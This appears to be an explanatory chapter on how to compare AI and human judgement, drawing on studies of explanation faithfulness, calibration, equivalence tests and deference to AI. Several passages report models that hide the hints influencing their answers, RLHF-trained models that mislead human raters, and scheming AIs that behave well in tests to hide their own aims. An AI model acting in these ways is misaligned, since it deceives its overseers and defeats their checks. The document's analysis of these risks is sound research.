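Letting non-experts research a model's explanation seems like an easy alternative to an audit. Recchia and colleagues studied how well this works by reanalysing earlier data and running two experiments.

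Recchia and colleagues reanalysed conversations from Bowman and colleagues' study, in which people working with a model had scored higher than either the people or the model alone. On the exam questions, people sent more messages before a wrong answer (5.6 on average) than before a correct one (4.5), and accuracy was highest when they sent none. A later run with a stronger model showed the same pattern. If careful questioning had exposed the model's mistakes, longer conversations might have led to better answers. On the questions about short stories, the length of the conversation made no significant difference.

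Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the exam questions they knew and otherwise trusted the model. This could raise scores without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 two-option questions right. A person knows 30 of the answers, including 10 that the model gets wrong, and would guess the rest. The person would score about 65 alone, but would score 80 by answering those 30 questions and accepting the model's answers to the others. This advantage over the model alone disappears once the model correctly answers every question whose answer the person knows.

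The data don't prove that this happened, because hard questions may have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But the suggestion fits the difference between the two tasks, since nobody could already know what happened in an unfamiliar story.

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions. For each question, they gave a probability, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and gave another probability. Everyone knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its own answers were correct on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options.

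| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People after talking to the model | 69% |
| People who also read arguments for both options | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Overall, people with the model did worse than the model alone (71% against 75%, p = 0.007). The arguments for both options made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but they helped when the model's own answer was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating.

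In 72 conversations, people chose correctly even though the model's original answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people found contradictions in what the model said, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Non-experts can therefore catch some errors by questioning a model. Recchia and colleagues warn that this would work less well on a model whose mistakes are consistent with one another.

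In the second experiment, people had more time and could use the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 UK freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability. Half of the participants also received a list of six points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

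The people with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Neither group beat GPT-4. On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Offering the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this.

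People can reasonably become somewhat more confident when a search finds nothing wrong, but their average confidence in wrong answers should still fall. Suppose people start out 75% confident, and research turns up a contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. Someone who finds no contradiction should move to 83%, and someone who finds one should drop to 27%. Average confidence across all the wrong answers would be about 60%. If the average rises instead, people must have treated weak evidence as strong or overlooked evidence against the answer. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

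According to their notes, several participants took the lack of any direct contradiction as proof that the AI was right. A wrong explanation can contain many true statements, and confirming them makes the explanation look more reliable.

The suggested points to research weren't very good either. For each of the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, a specialist judged whether each of the six suggestions would help a non-expert find the right answer. The specialists didn't know which suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority. They considered only 39% of all the suggestions useful, and 55% of the high-priority ones.

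Another ten people used only a search engine and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else. But their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the other groups. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the same AI answers seems to have pulled people towards the same score. Recchia and colleagues didn't assign these ten at random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

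GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are old models, so the gap between people and AI in these experiments is weak evidence about today's systems. The confirmation bias was found in people, who may have even more reason to defer to a better model. Recchia and colleagues caution that the bias may not occur under stronger methods such as extended debate, or when experts do the checking.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

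The schoolteacher may sincerely say she chose A because netting blocks insects, and still be wrong about why she chose it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair 40% of the time and the leftmost 12%. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and almost all denied it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain a choice with a plausible theory of why someone would make it, because they can't observe the process that produced it. Nisbett and Wilson accept that such explanations are often accurate when the real cause is also the obvious one. Written reasons about virology may therefore be more reliable than reasons for preferring one of four identical products.

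Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it describes what produced the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes an instruction that warns models against stating something that wasn't a real reason or leaving out something that was.

A common test for omissions in a model's explanation is to plant a hint in the question, such as a note that an expert favours option C. If the model then switches to C, the hint influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

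In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced its answers. The average was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. A model's developer and training method predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

A test-maker who saves only the models' final answers would miss most of the acknowledgements. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but in only 28.6% of their final answers. The rates also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

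*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the usual interpretation of these tests, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation that omits one influence may still describe others correctly. Mentioning the hint doesn't prove that it influenced the answer either, so searching for particular words can mislead in both directions.

Other tests interfere with the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several, including asking for an answer before any reasoning, inserting a mistake into the reasoning, and replacing the reasoning with filler. If the answer stays the same each time, the written reasoning probably wasn't needed to reach it.

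Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured which steps in a model's solution to a mathematics problem affect its final answer. They restarted the model 50 times from each step and counted how often it reached the same answer. In one solution, a remark about a possible error in the problem setup did not change how often this happened. A similar remark about the position of one point raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Other models that read the solutions were only partly able to identify the important steps. After special training, they did fairly well on solutions with wrong answers but still poorly on those with right ones.

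Du and colleagues also found that larger models, and a model allowed to think at length, did better mainly because they were more likely to reach the right answer before writing the first step. These were small models solving mathematics problems, but the result shows why an explanation can look like how a model reached its answer, even when the model would have given that answer anyway.

A test-maker can give people and models the same hint and compare how often each acknowledges its influence. Suppose 1,000 people judge pair 12, and half of them, chosen at random, also read a note saying that a well-known virologist favours B. If 250 choose B without the note and 350 with it, the note changed about 100 choices. If 25 people mention the note in their reasons, at most about a quarter of those it influenced acknowledged it. The test-maker can calculate the same figure for the model from 500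 runs with the note and 500 without.

Whether unfaithful reasons matter depends on what the funder wants from the judge. The argument that B must work three times as long as its pilot is just as useful to the funder whether or not it led the teacher to choose A. But a funder who wants to know how well the teacher will judge next year's proposals needs to know what drives her choices. Changing the proposals and seeing whether her verdicts change is better evidence of that than anything she writes.

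### Explanations that people find convincing

Developers often train a model by having people rate its answers, then making the highly rated kinds of answers more likely. If the raters can't spot a mistake, this training can reward the model for hiding it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge models' answers to questions about long texts and to programming tasks. People had only a few minutes to check each answer. Training on human approval made the models' answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks. The models were small by today's standards and the checking time was short, so we can't infer from these figures how often current chatbots mislead people.

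Later research suggests that the problem isn't limited to human raters. Young describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which automated training rewarded a model for using hints to the answer. The model used the hints more and more, but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, people became more confident in wrong answers even though nobody had trained GPT-4 specifically to convince them. Recchia and colleagues note that a model with such training would be a harder test for any checking method.

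Training can also make models better at predicting their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether particular edits to a prompt would change their own answers, using the measured results of those edits. The models improved on new kinds of prompts as well. Results were mixed when the researchers trained models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour, which are also much harder to check than yes/no predictions.

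### When to collect reasons and when to hide them

The test-maker should collect reasons from both judges before the outcomes are known, because a judge who writes them afterwards may fit them to the result. Asking for reasons before the verdict lets them influence it, but may also change the verdict a judge would otherwise have given. If each explanation takes the teacher five minutes, 40 pairs add more than three hours to her work. The test-maker can instead ask both judges for reasons on a random half of the pairs, then compare accuracy with and without reasons. Each explanation should have a length limit and identify the part of the proposal that supports each claim.

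Anyone scoring verdicts against real outcomes needs only the judges' picks and probabilities. A virologist whose answers stand in for real outcomes shouldn't see either judge's reasons before reaching a verdict. Non-experts can check quotations and arithmetic, but shouldn't decide from the explanations which judge was right. Expert auditors need to see the reasons without knowing who wrote them or what the outcomes were.

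A funder choosing between proposals A and B now has no answer key and may have only explanations to go on. The funder has some reason to ask the model for the best case for each proposal before asking which it would choose. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who had read the arguments for both sides were no more accurate overall, but they were better at rejecting the model's answer when it was wrong.

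## What a win, a tie or a loss shows

In the virology test, the model picked correctly in 28 pairs and the teacher in 24. A funder can't conclude from this score alone that the model is the better judge of research, because several faults in a test can produce such a score. Most could just as easily have put the teacher ahead.

### Explaining a win or a loss

| Explanation | Why the model might win | Why the model might lose | Check |
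|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Its training covered plant virology. | The teacher has a botany degree. | Pretest both judges, and repeat the test with titles only. |
| Unequal elicitation | The teacher had to rush. | The model could reply only with a single letter. | Relax the limits on some pairs and see whether the gap changes. |
| Leakage | It had read some of the results. | The teacher had heard about them. | Score separately the pairs whose results came out after both had answered. |
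| Chance | The pairs happened to suit it. | The pairs happened to suit the teacher. | Use McNemar's test, with the number of pairs fixed beforehand. |
| Skewed questions | The test-maker kept pairs that people had found hard. | The test-maker kept pairs that earlier models had got wrong. | Draw the pairs at random from a full list. |

An easy set of questions is harder to spot, so the test-maker should also score a simple rule, such as always choosing the more modest proposal. If that rule would have been right in 27 pairs and the model was right in 28, the model's score may show only that it tends to choose modest proposals.

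Test-makers can rarely rule out a fault, but they can work out how large it would have to be to explain the result. Suppose a larger test has 400 pairs, and the model gets 280 right and the teacher 240. If the model's judgement is no better than hers, each result it has already read raises its expected score on that pair from 0.6 to 1, so it would need to have read 100 results to gain its lead of 40. If only 20 results were public in time for the model to have read them, according to the laboratories' records, leakage explains about eight of the 40.

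The same approach works for tiredness. Suppose the teacher was right on 63% of the first 300 pairs and 51% of the last 100. If she had kept up her early accuracy, she would have got 252 right instead of 240, so tiredness might explain 12 of the 40.

When the model loses, the same checks apply, but a better prompt or a newer model may soon reverse the result.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean equal

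The model's lead of 28 to 24 wasn't significant, but the model could still be anywhere from eight points worse than the teacher to 28 points better (95% interval). With only four pairs, no result could be significant, however unequal the judges were.

An *equivalence test* starts by assuming that the judges differ by at least some margin, rather than that they are equal, and the data have to rule out a difference that large. The margin should be the smallest gap that would change somebody's decision. A funder who would switch advisers for a ten-point gain in accuracy, but not for less, should set it at ten points.

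The test-maker then runs two tests, one against the possibility that the model is at least ten points better and one against the possibility that it is at least ten points worse. If both p-values are below 0.05, the judges are equivalent within that margin. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −10 and +10 gives the same answer more quickly. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% risk of error at one end.

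The table assumes that the judges disagree on 35% of pairs, as the teacher and the model did.

| Pairs | Model's lead | 90% interval | Equivalent within 10 points? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 points | −5 to +25 | No | No |
| 400 | 2 points | −3 to +7 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 2 points | +1 to +3 | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the model's lead is statistically significant and the judges are also equivalent. This means the model is better, but by too little to matter to this funder.

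The test-maker has to fix the margin before seeing any answers. Otherwise, someone who saw the interval in the second row could choose a margin of seven points and announce a tie. A smaller margin also takes more pairs to test. If the judges are equal, about 300 pairs give an 80% chance of showing that they are within ten points of each other, but a five-point margin takes about 1,200 pairs for the same chance.

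Real results can be read in the same way. In spring 2026, the Metaculus bots' score against the professionals had a 95% interval of −4.9 to +2.4, which corresponds to a 90% interval of roughly −4.3 to +1.8. The bots would score −5 if they gave about 67% to an event that happened and the professionals gave it 70%. If Metaculus had set a five-point margin beforehand, the result would have counted as a tie.

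Even if a test proves that the human and the model score equally, their judgement may differ. The model's prior knowledge may have made up for a bad prompt. If both got 39 of 40 questions right, the questions were probably too easy to separate them. If both got about 20 right, the questions may have been too hard for anyone.

### What accuracy hides

Two judges can be equally accurate even if one is much more useful than the other. The first three judges below each get 24 of 40 pairs right.

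| Judge | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Says 90% every time | 60% | 0.33 |
| Says 60% every time | 60% | 0.24 |
| Says 90% on ten pairs (nine right) and 50% on 30 pairs (15 right) | 60% | 0.21 |
| Says 50% every time | – | 0.25 |

The first judge's probabilities are worse than no information, but a funder who knows the judge's record can easily correct them by reading every "90%" as 60%, which brings the score down to 0.24.

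The third judge knows which picks to trust, an advantage that no such correction can give the other two. A funder with money for only ten experiments could follow that judge's ten confident picks and expect nine to succeed, while ten picks from either of the others would yield about six successes.

### Knowing which predictions to trust

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts and models can tell their good predictions from their bad ones. Its 405 questions come from physics, biology and chemistry papers published after 31 March 2025. Each question describes an experiment and asks for its result. A schoolteacher could attempt some of them, such as whether white-faced or brown capuchin monkeys are more tolerant of each other and better at opening puzzle boxes. Others ask for a measurement, such as how much two treatments differ in a score for tendon healing in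 rats.

The human judges were experts, and about three-quarters of them had doctorates. Sehwag and colleagues matched them to questions by speciality, though sometimes loosely. For example, the specialities listed for quantum physics questions include zoology. Fifteen models answered the same questions without web access and scored between 14% and 26%, while the experts scored about 20%.

| Questions | Experts | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
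|---|---|---|---|
| All 405 | 20.2% | 25.3% | 23.1% |
| Chemistry | 8.8% | 26.1% | 15.7% |
| Biology | 23.2% | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| Physics | 26.0% | 26.0% | 26.3% |
| Multiple choice | 26.5% | 36.2% | 33.5% |
| Written answer | 22.1% | 22.4% | 17.8% |
| Number | 8.9% | 12.8% | 14.0% |

The scores are low partly because the marking was strict. A written answer had to meet every point on a list, and the list for one question about fear in mice had seven points. Multiple-choice questions had three or four options, so guessing would score about the same as the experts' 26.5%.

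Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the 15 models and led the experts by about 20 questions. This lead is weak evidence that it judges better than they do, because the p-value would be about 0.1 if their errors were independent, and picking the best of 15 models makes a lead by chance more likely. Gemini also marked the written answers, including its own, but scores did not differ significantly when GPT-5.2 marked them, so favouritism is unlikely to explain the lead.

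The larger difference was in how well the judges' own ratings of the questions predicted their accuracy. They rated how feasible each question was to answer without running the experiment, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very feasible). Experts were right on about 5% of the questions they rated least feasible and about 80% of those they rated most feasible. Models were right on about 20% whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could therefore act on the experts' predictions when they considered a question feasible, but it couldn't use a model's ratings to choose which of the model's predictions to act on.

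The 80% can't come from more than about 100 questions, because the experts gave only 82 right answers in total. Even if it came from just 20 questions, with 16 right, the Wilson interval would run from 58% to 92%, far above the models' 20%, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap.

Unequal conditions are harder to rule out. One expert predicted a particle-physics measurement by citing an earlier experiment with nearly the same result, including the figure number, and rated the question very feasible. If experts could consult the literature while models couldn't, the experts had help with both the answer and the rating. An expert who found the new paper itself would be confident and right without predicting anything. The particle-physics example also shows that a feasibility rating can depend on knowing the field, so a schoolteacher might not rate questions nearly as well.

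The models were less confident on harder questions, but to different degrees. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence fell from 3.8 out of 5 on multiple-choice questions to 2.2 on numerical ones, where it was right less than half as often. Gemini's fell only from 4.4 to 4.2. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's models may not be as poorly calibrated.

Sehwag and colleagues also asked every judge to answer again with background facts that experts had selected. The models gained about three points on average and the experts less than one. This doesn't show that models make better use of background facts, because the experts had already committed to an answer while the models started afresh. The expert in the particle-physics example repeated the earlier answer almost word for word. When models wrote their own background notes first, most did worse than without notes.

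### Whether a result applies to other subjects

Gemini beat the experts by 20 questions, about 18 of them in chemistry. A test with only physics questions would have shown a tie, and one with only chemistry questions a large win. Different people answered in each subject, so Gemini's larger lead in chemistry may partly reflect which chemists took part.

A funder who wants to use a model in a new subject needs results from many subjects. Suppose a model beats laypeople by an average of ten points across ten randomly chosen subjects, and its lead varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 12 points. The 95% interval for the average lead is +1 to +19, so the model is better overall. But because subjects differ, the corresponding interval for its lead in one new subject is about −18 to +38. The model would probably be ahead in a little over three-quarters of new subjects, but the funder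 can't tell beforehand whether a particular subject, such as plant virology, is one of them.

A high score on another test doesn't settle this either. In *SciPredict*, models' accuracy had a correlation of about 0.46 with their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. That accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy, and with so few models the correlation could be due to chance.

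Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known study of how well people's judgement transfers between subjects. Over about two decades, he collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They were hardly more accurate inside their specialities than outside them. Careful news readers who specialised in another region did about as well as the regional specialists.

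Tetlock's outsiders were professionals in neighbouring areas, so his result may not show that good judgement carries over from one subject to another. Undergraduates who read short briefings did clearly worse than both the specialists and the outsiders. Political forecasters also get slow and ambiguous feedback, which may keep specialists from learning as much as virologists do from experiments. Tetlock's result therefore supports using a good general forecaster on a nearby political question, but it gives little evidence about schoolteachers or viruses.

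In 2026, AI researchers and forecasters argued over how much weight to give superforecasters' opinions on the future of AI. Critics held that a good record of forecasting geopolitics is no reason to defer to someone about AI, because people with excellent judgement in one area often have poor judgement in another. They pointed out that superforecasters had repeatedly underestimated how fast AI systems would improve on standard tests. Some critics who had talked to professional forecasters said many of them knew little about the main arguments for AI being dangerous or transformative, and had little interest in them.

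Defenders replied that AI's effects depend on technical progress, regulation and how quickly businesses adopt it, and that nobody has a proven record in all of these. They accepted that the poor predictions should lower trust in superforecasters, but asked by how much, since predicting test scores correctly doesn't make someone right about AI's effects on society. They also objected that critics were judging the forecasters' arguments by their own disputed views, and that AI safety researchers could be in a bubble themselves. One critic answered that it is legitimate to judge people partly by the quality of their arguments, even though this means relying on your own views.

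The critics have a strong case on technical progress, where there is a record of failed predictions. That record is weaker evidence about laws or jobs. Both groups could predict AI revenue, regulation and adoption over the next two years, which would show whose skill extends to those subjects. The same dispute arises whenever someone cites a model's forecasting record as a reason to trust it on virology.

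### Consulting the model

Suppose the test-maker has ruled out the other explanations, and the model does judge better on plant virology. If the funder can consult only one judge, they have good reason to prefer the model's pick. They can usually consult more than one, so the next question is whether one judge adds anything to the other.

This depends on how much their errors overlap. The table compares two cases in which the model is right 70% of the time and the teacher 60%.

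| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model right when the teacher agrees | 78% | 69% |
| Model right when the teacher disagrees | 61% | 73% |
| At least one of them right | 88% | 76% |

If the teacher's errors are independent of the model's, she is worth consulting even though she is the worse judge, because her agreement is a reason to trust the model's pick and her disagreement is a reason to look again. If both respond to the same misleading clues, her agreement provides no reassurance.

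The bottom row shows the most anyone could gain by choosing between the two picks. In the original test, at least one of them was right in 33 pairs, five more than the model alone. To benefit, the funder needs a way to settle the 14 disagreements. Always following the model gives 28 correct picks in total and tossing a coin gives 26 on average, so the funder has to choose correctly in at least ten of the 14 to do better than the model. Following whoever is more confident won't help if the model's confidence is always 90% and the teacher's is always 60%, because the funder would always follow the model.

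*SciPredict* suggests a more promising division of work. The models' own feasibility ratings were almost useless, but the models were more accurate on questions that experts had rated feasible. An expert could therefore sort the questions and let the model answer the ones they rate feasible. Nobody has shown that laypeople can sort the questions as well as experts can.

These calculations assume that the funder uses both answers sensibly, but people often don't. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people who consulted a model did worse than the model alone. A test of whether people should consult a model therefore needs a third group, who see the model's answer before giving their own. If this group does better than people working alone, consulting the model helps. If it also does worse than the model alone, its members are overruling the model when they shouldn't.

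### Deferring to the model

A funder who consults the model reads its answer and then decides, while one who defers adopts every pick without checking. Deference needs stronger evidence because nobody would catch a bad mistake. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Suppose each correct pick is worth one point to the funder and wrong picks do no harm, except for one of the model's 12, which does ten points of damage. The model's 28 correct picks then leave it with a total of 18 points, less than the teacher's 24.

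*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, examines a much larger case, in which people hand AIs almost all the work of managing AI's risks, including building safer successors and deciding strategy. In full deference, people trust the AIs with everything and couldn't stop them if they turned out to be seeking power. In partial deference, AIs might do the research while people make the strategic decisions. A virology funder could similarly let a model rank routine proposals but reserve decisions about dangerous viruses for itself.

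The work in Redwood's case is so hard to check that there may be no answer key at all. Redwood Research suggests several ways to test an AI on such work:

- Give it a comparable field that people understand better, such as string theory, and keep the known results out of its training.
- Try it on smaller problems from the real field, where people can still judge the answers.
- See whether it can reproduce or improve on research that nobody has published.
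- Ask it for forecasts, which require some of the same strategic skills and eventually have outcomes. This works best if its developers haven't trained it to forecast.

All of these tests extrapolate from work that people can check to work they can't. Redwood proposes measuring how far this extrapolation is safe by training AIs with weaker human checks than the best available, then testing them with the best. If the AIs do much worse than the weak checks suggested, people should expect a similar shortfall on work that even the best checkers can't assess.

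Human judgement may also be a poor standard. In philosophy or strategy, more effort doesn't reliably produce a correct answer, so an AI that scores well may just be imitating human opinion. Redwood also assumes in its proposals that someone has separately ruled out *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in tests to hide aims of its own. No score from a test like the virology one can rule out scheming. Even if it has been ruled out, Redwood expects such tests to help developers improve their AIs but not to give a high level of assurance.

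Some people object that AI safety experts disagree too deeply for any AI to be reliable enough for this work. Redwood replies that human researchers would face the same disagreements, so the AIs need only match the best human experts. The comparison is fair, but experts who disagree will probably make different mistakes, while thousands of copies of one model may all make the same one. Redwood suggests combining several styles of reasoning to reduce this risk. It would still prefer more time for safety work, and recommends deferring to AIs quickly only if there is no way to get it.

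Redwood also wants the AIs and people to keep checking how well deference is working, so that people can take decisions back. If a virology funder's model decides 400 pairs of proposals a year, the funder could check it cheaply by choosing 20 pairs at random and paying for both experiments in each. The results would show how often the model turns down good proposals.
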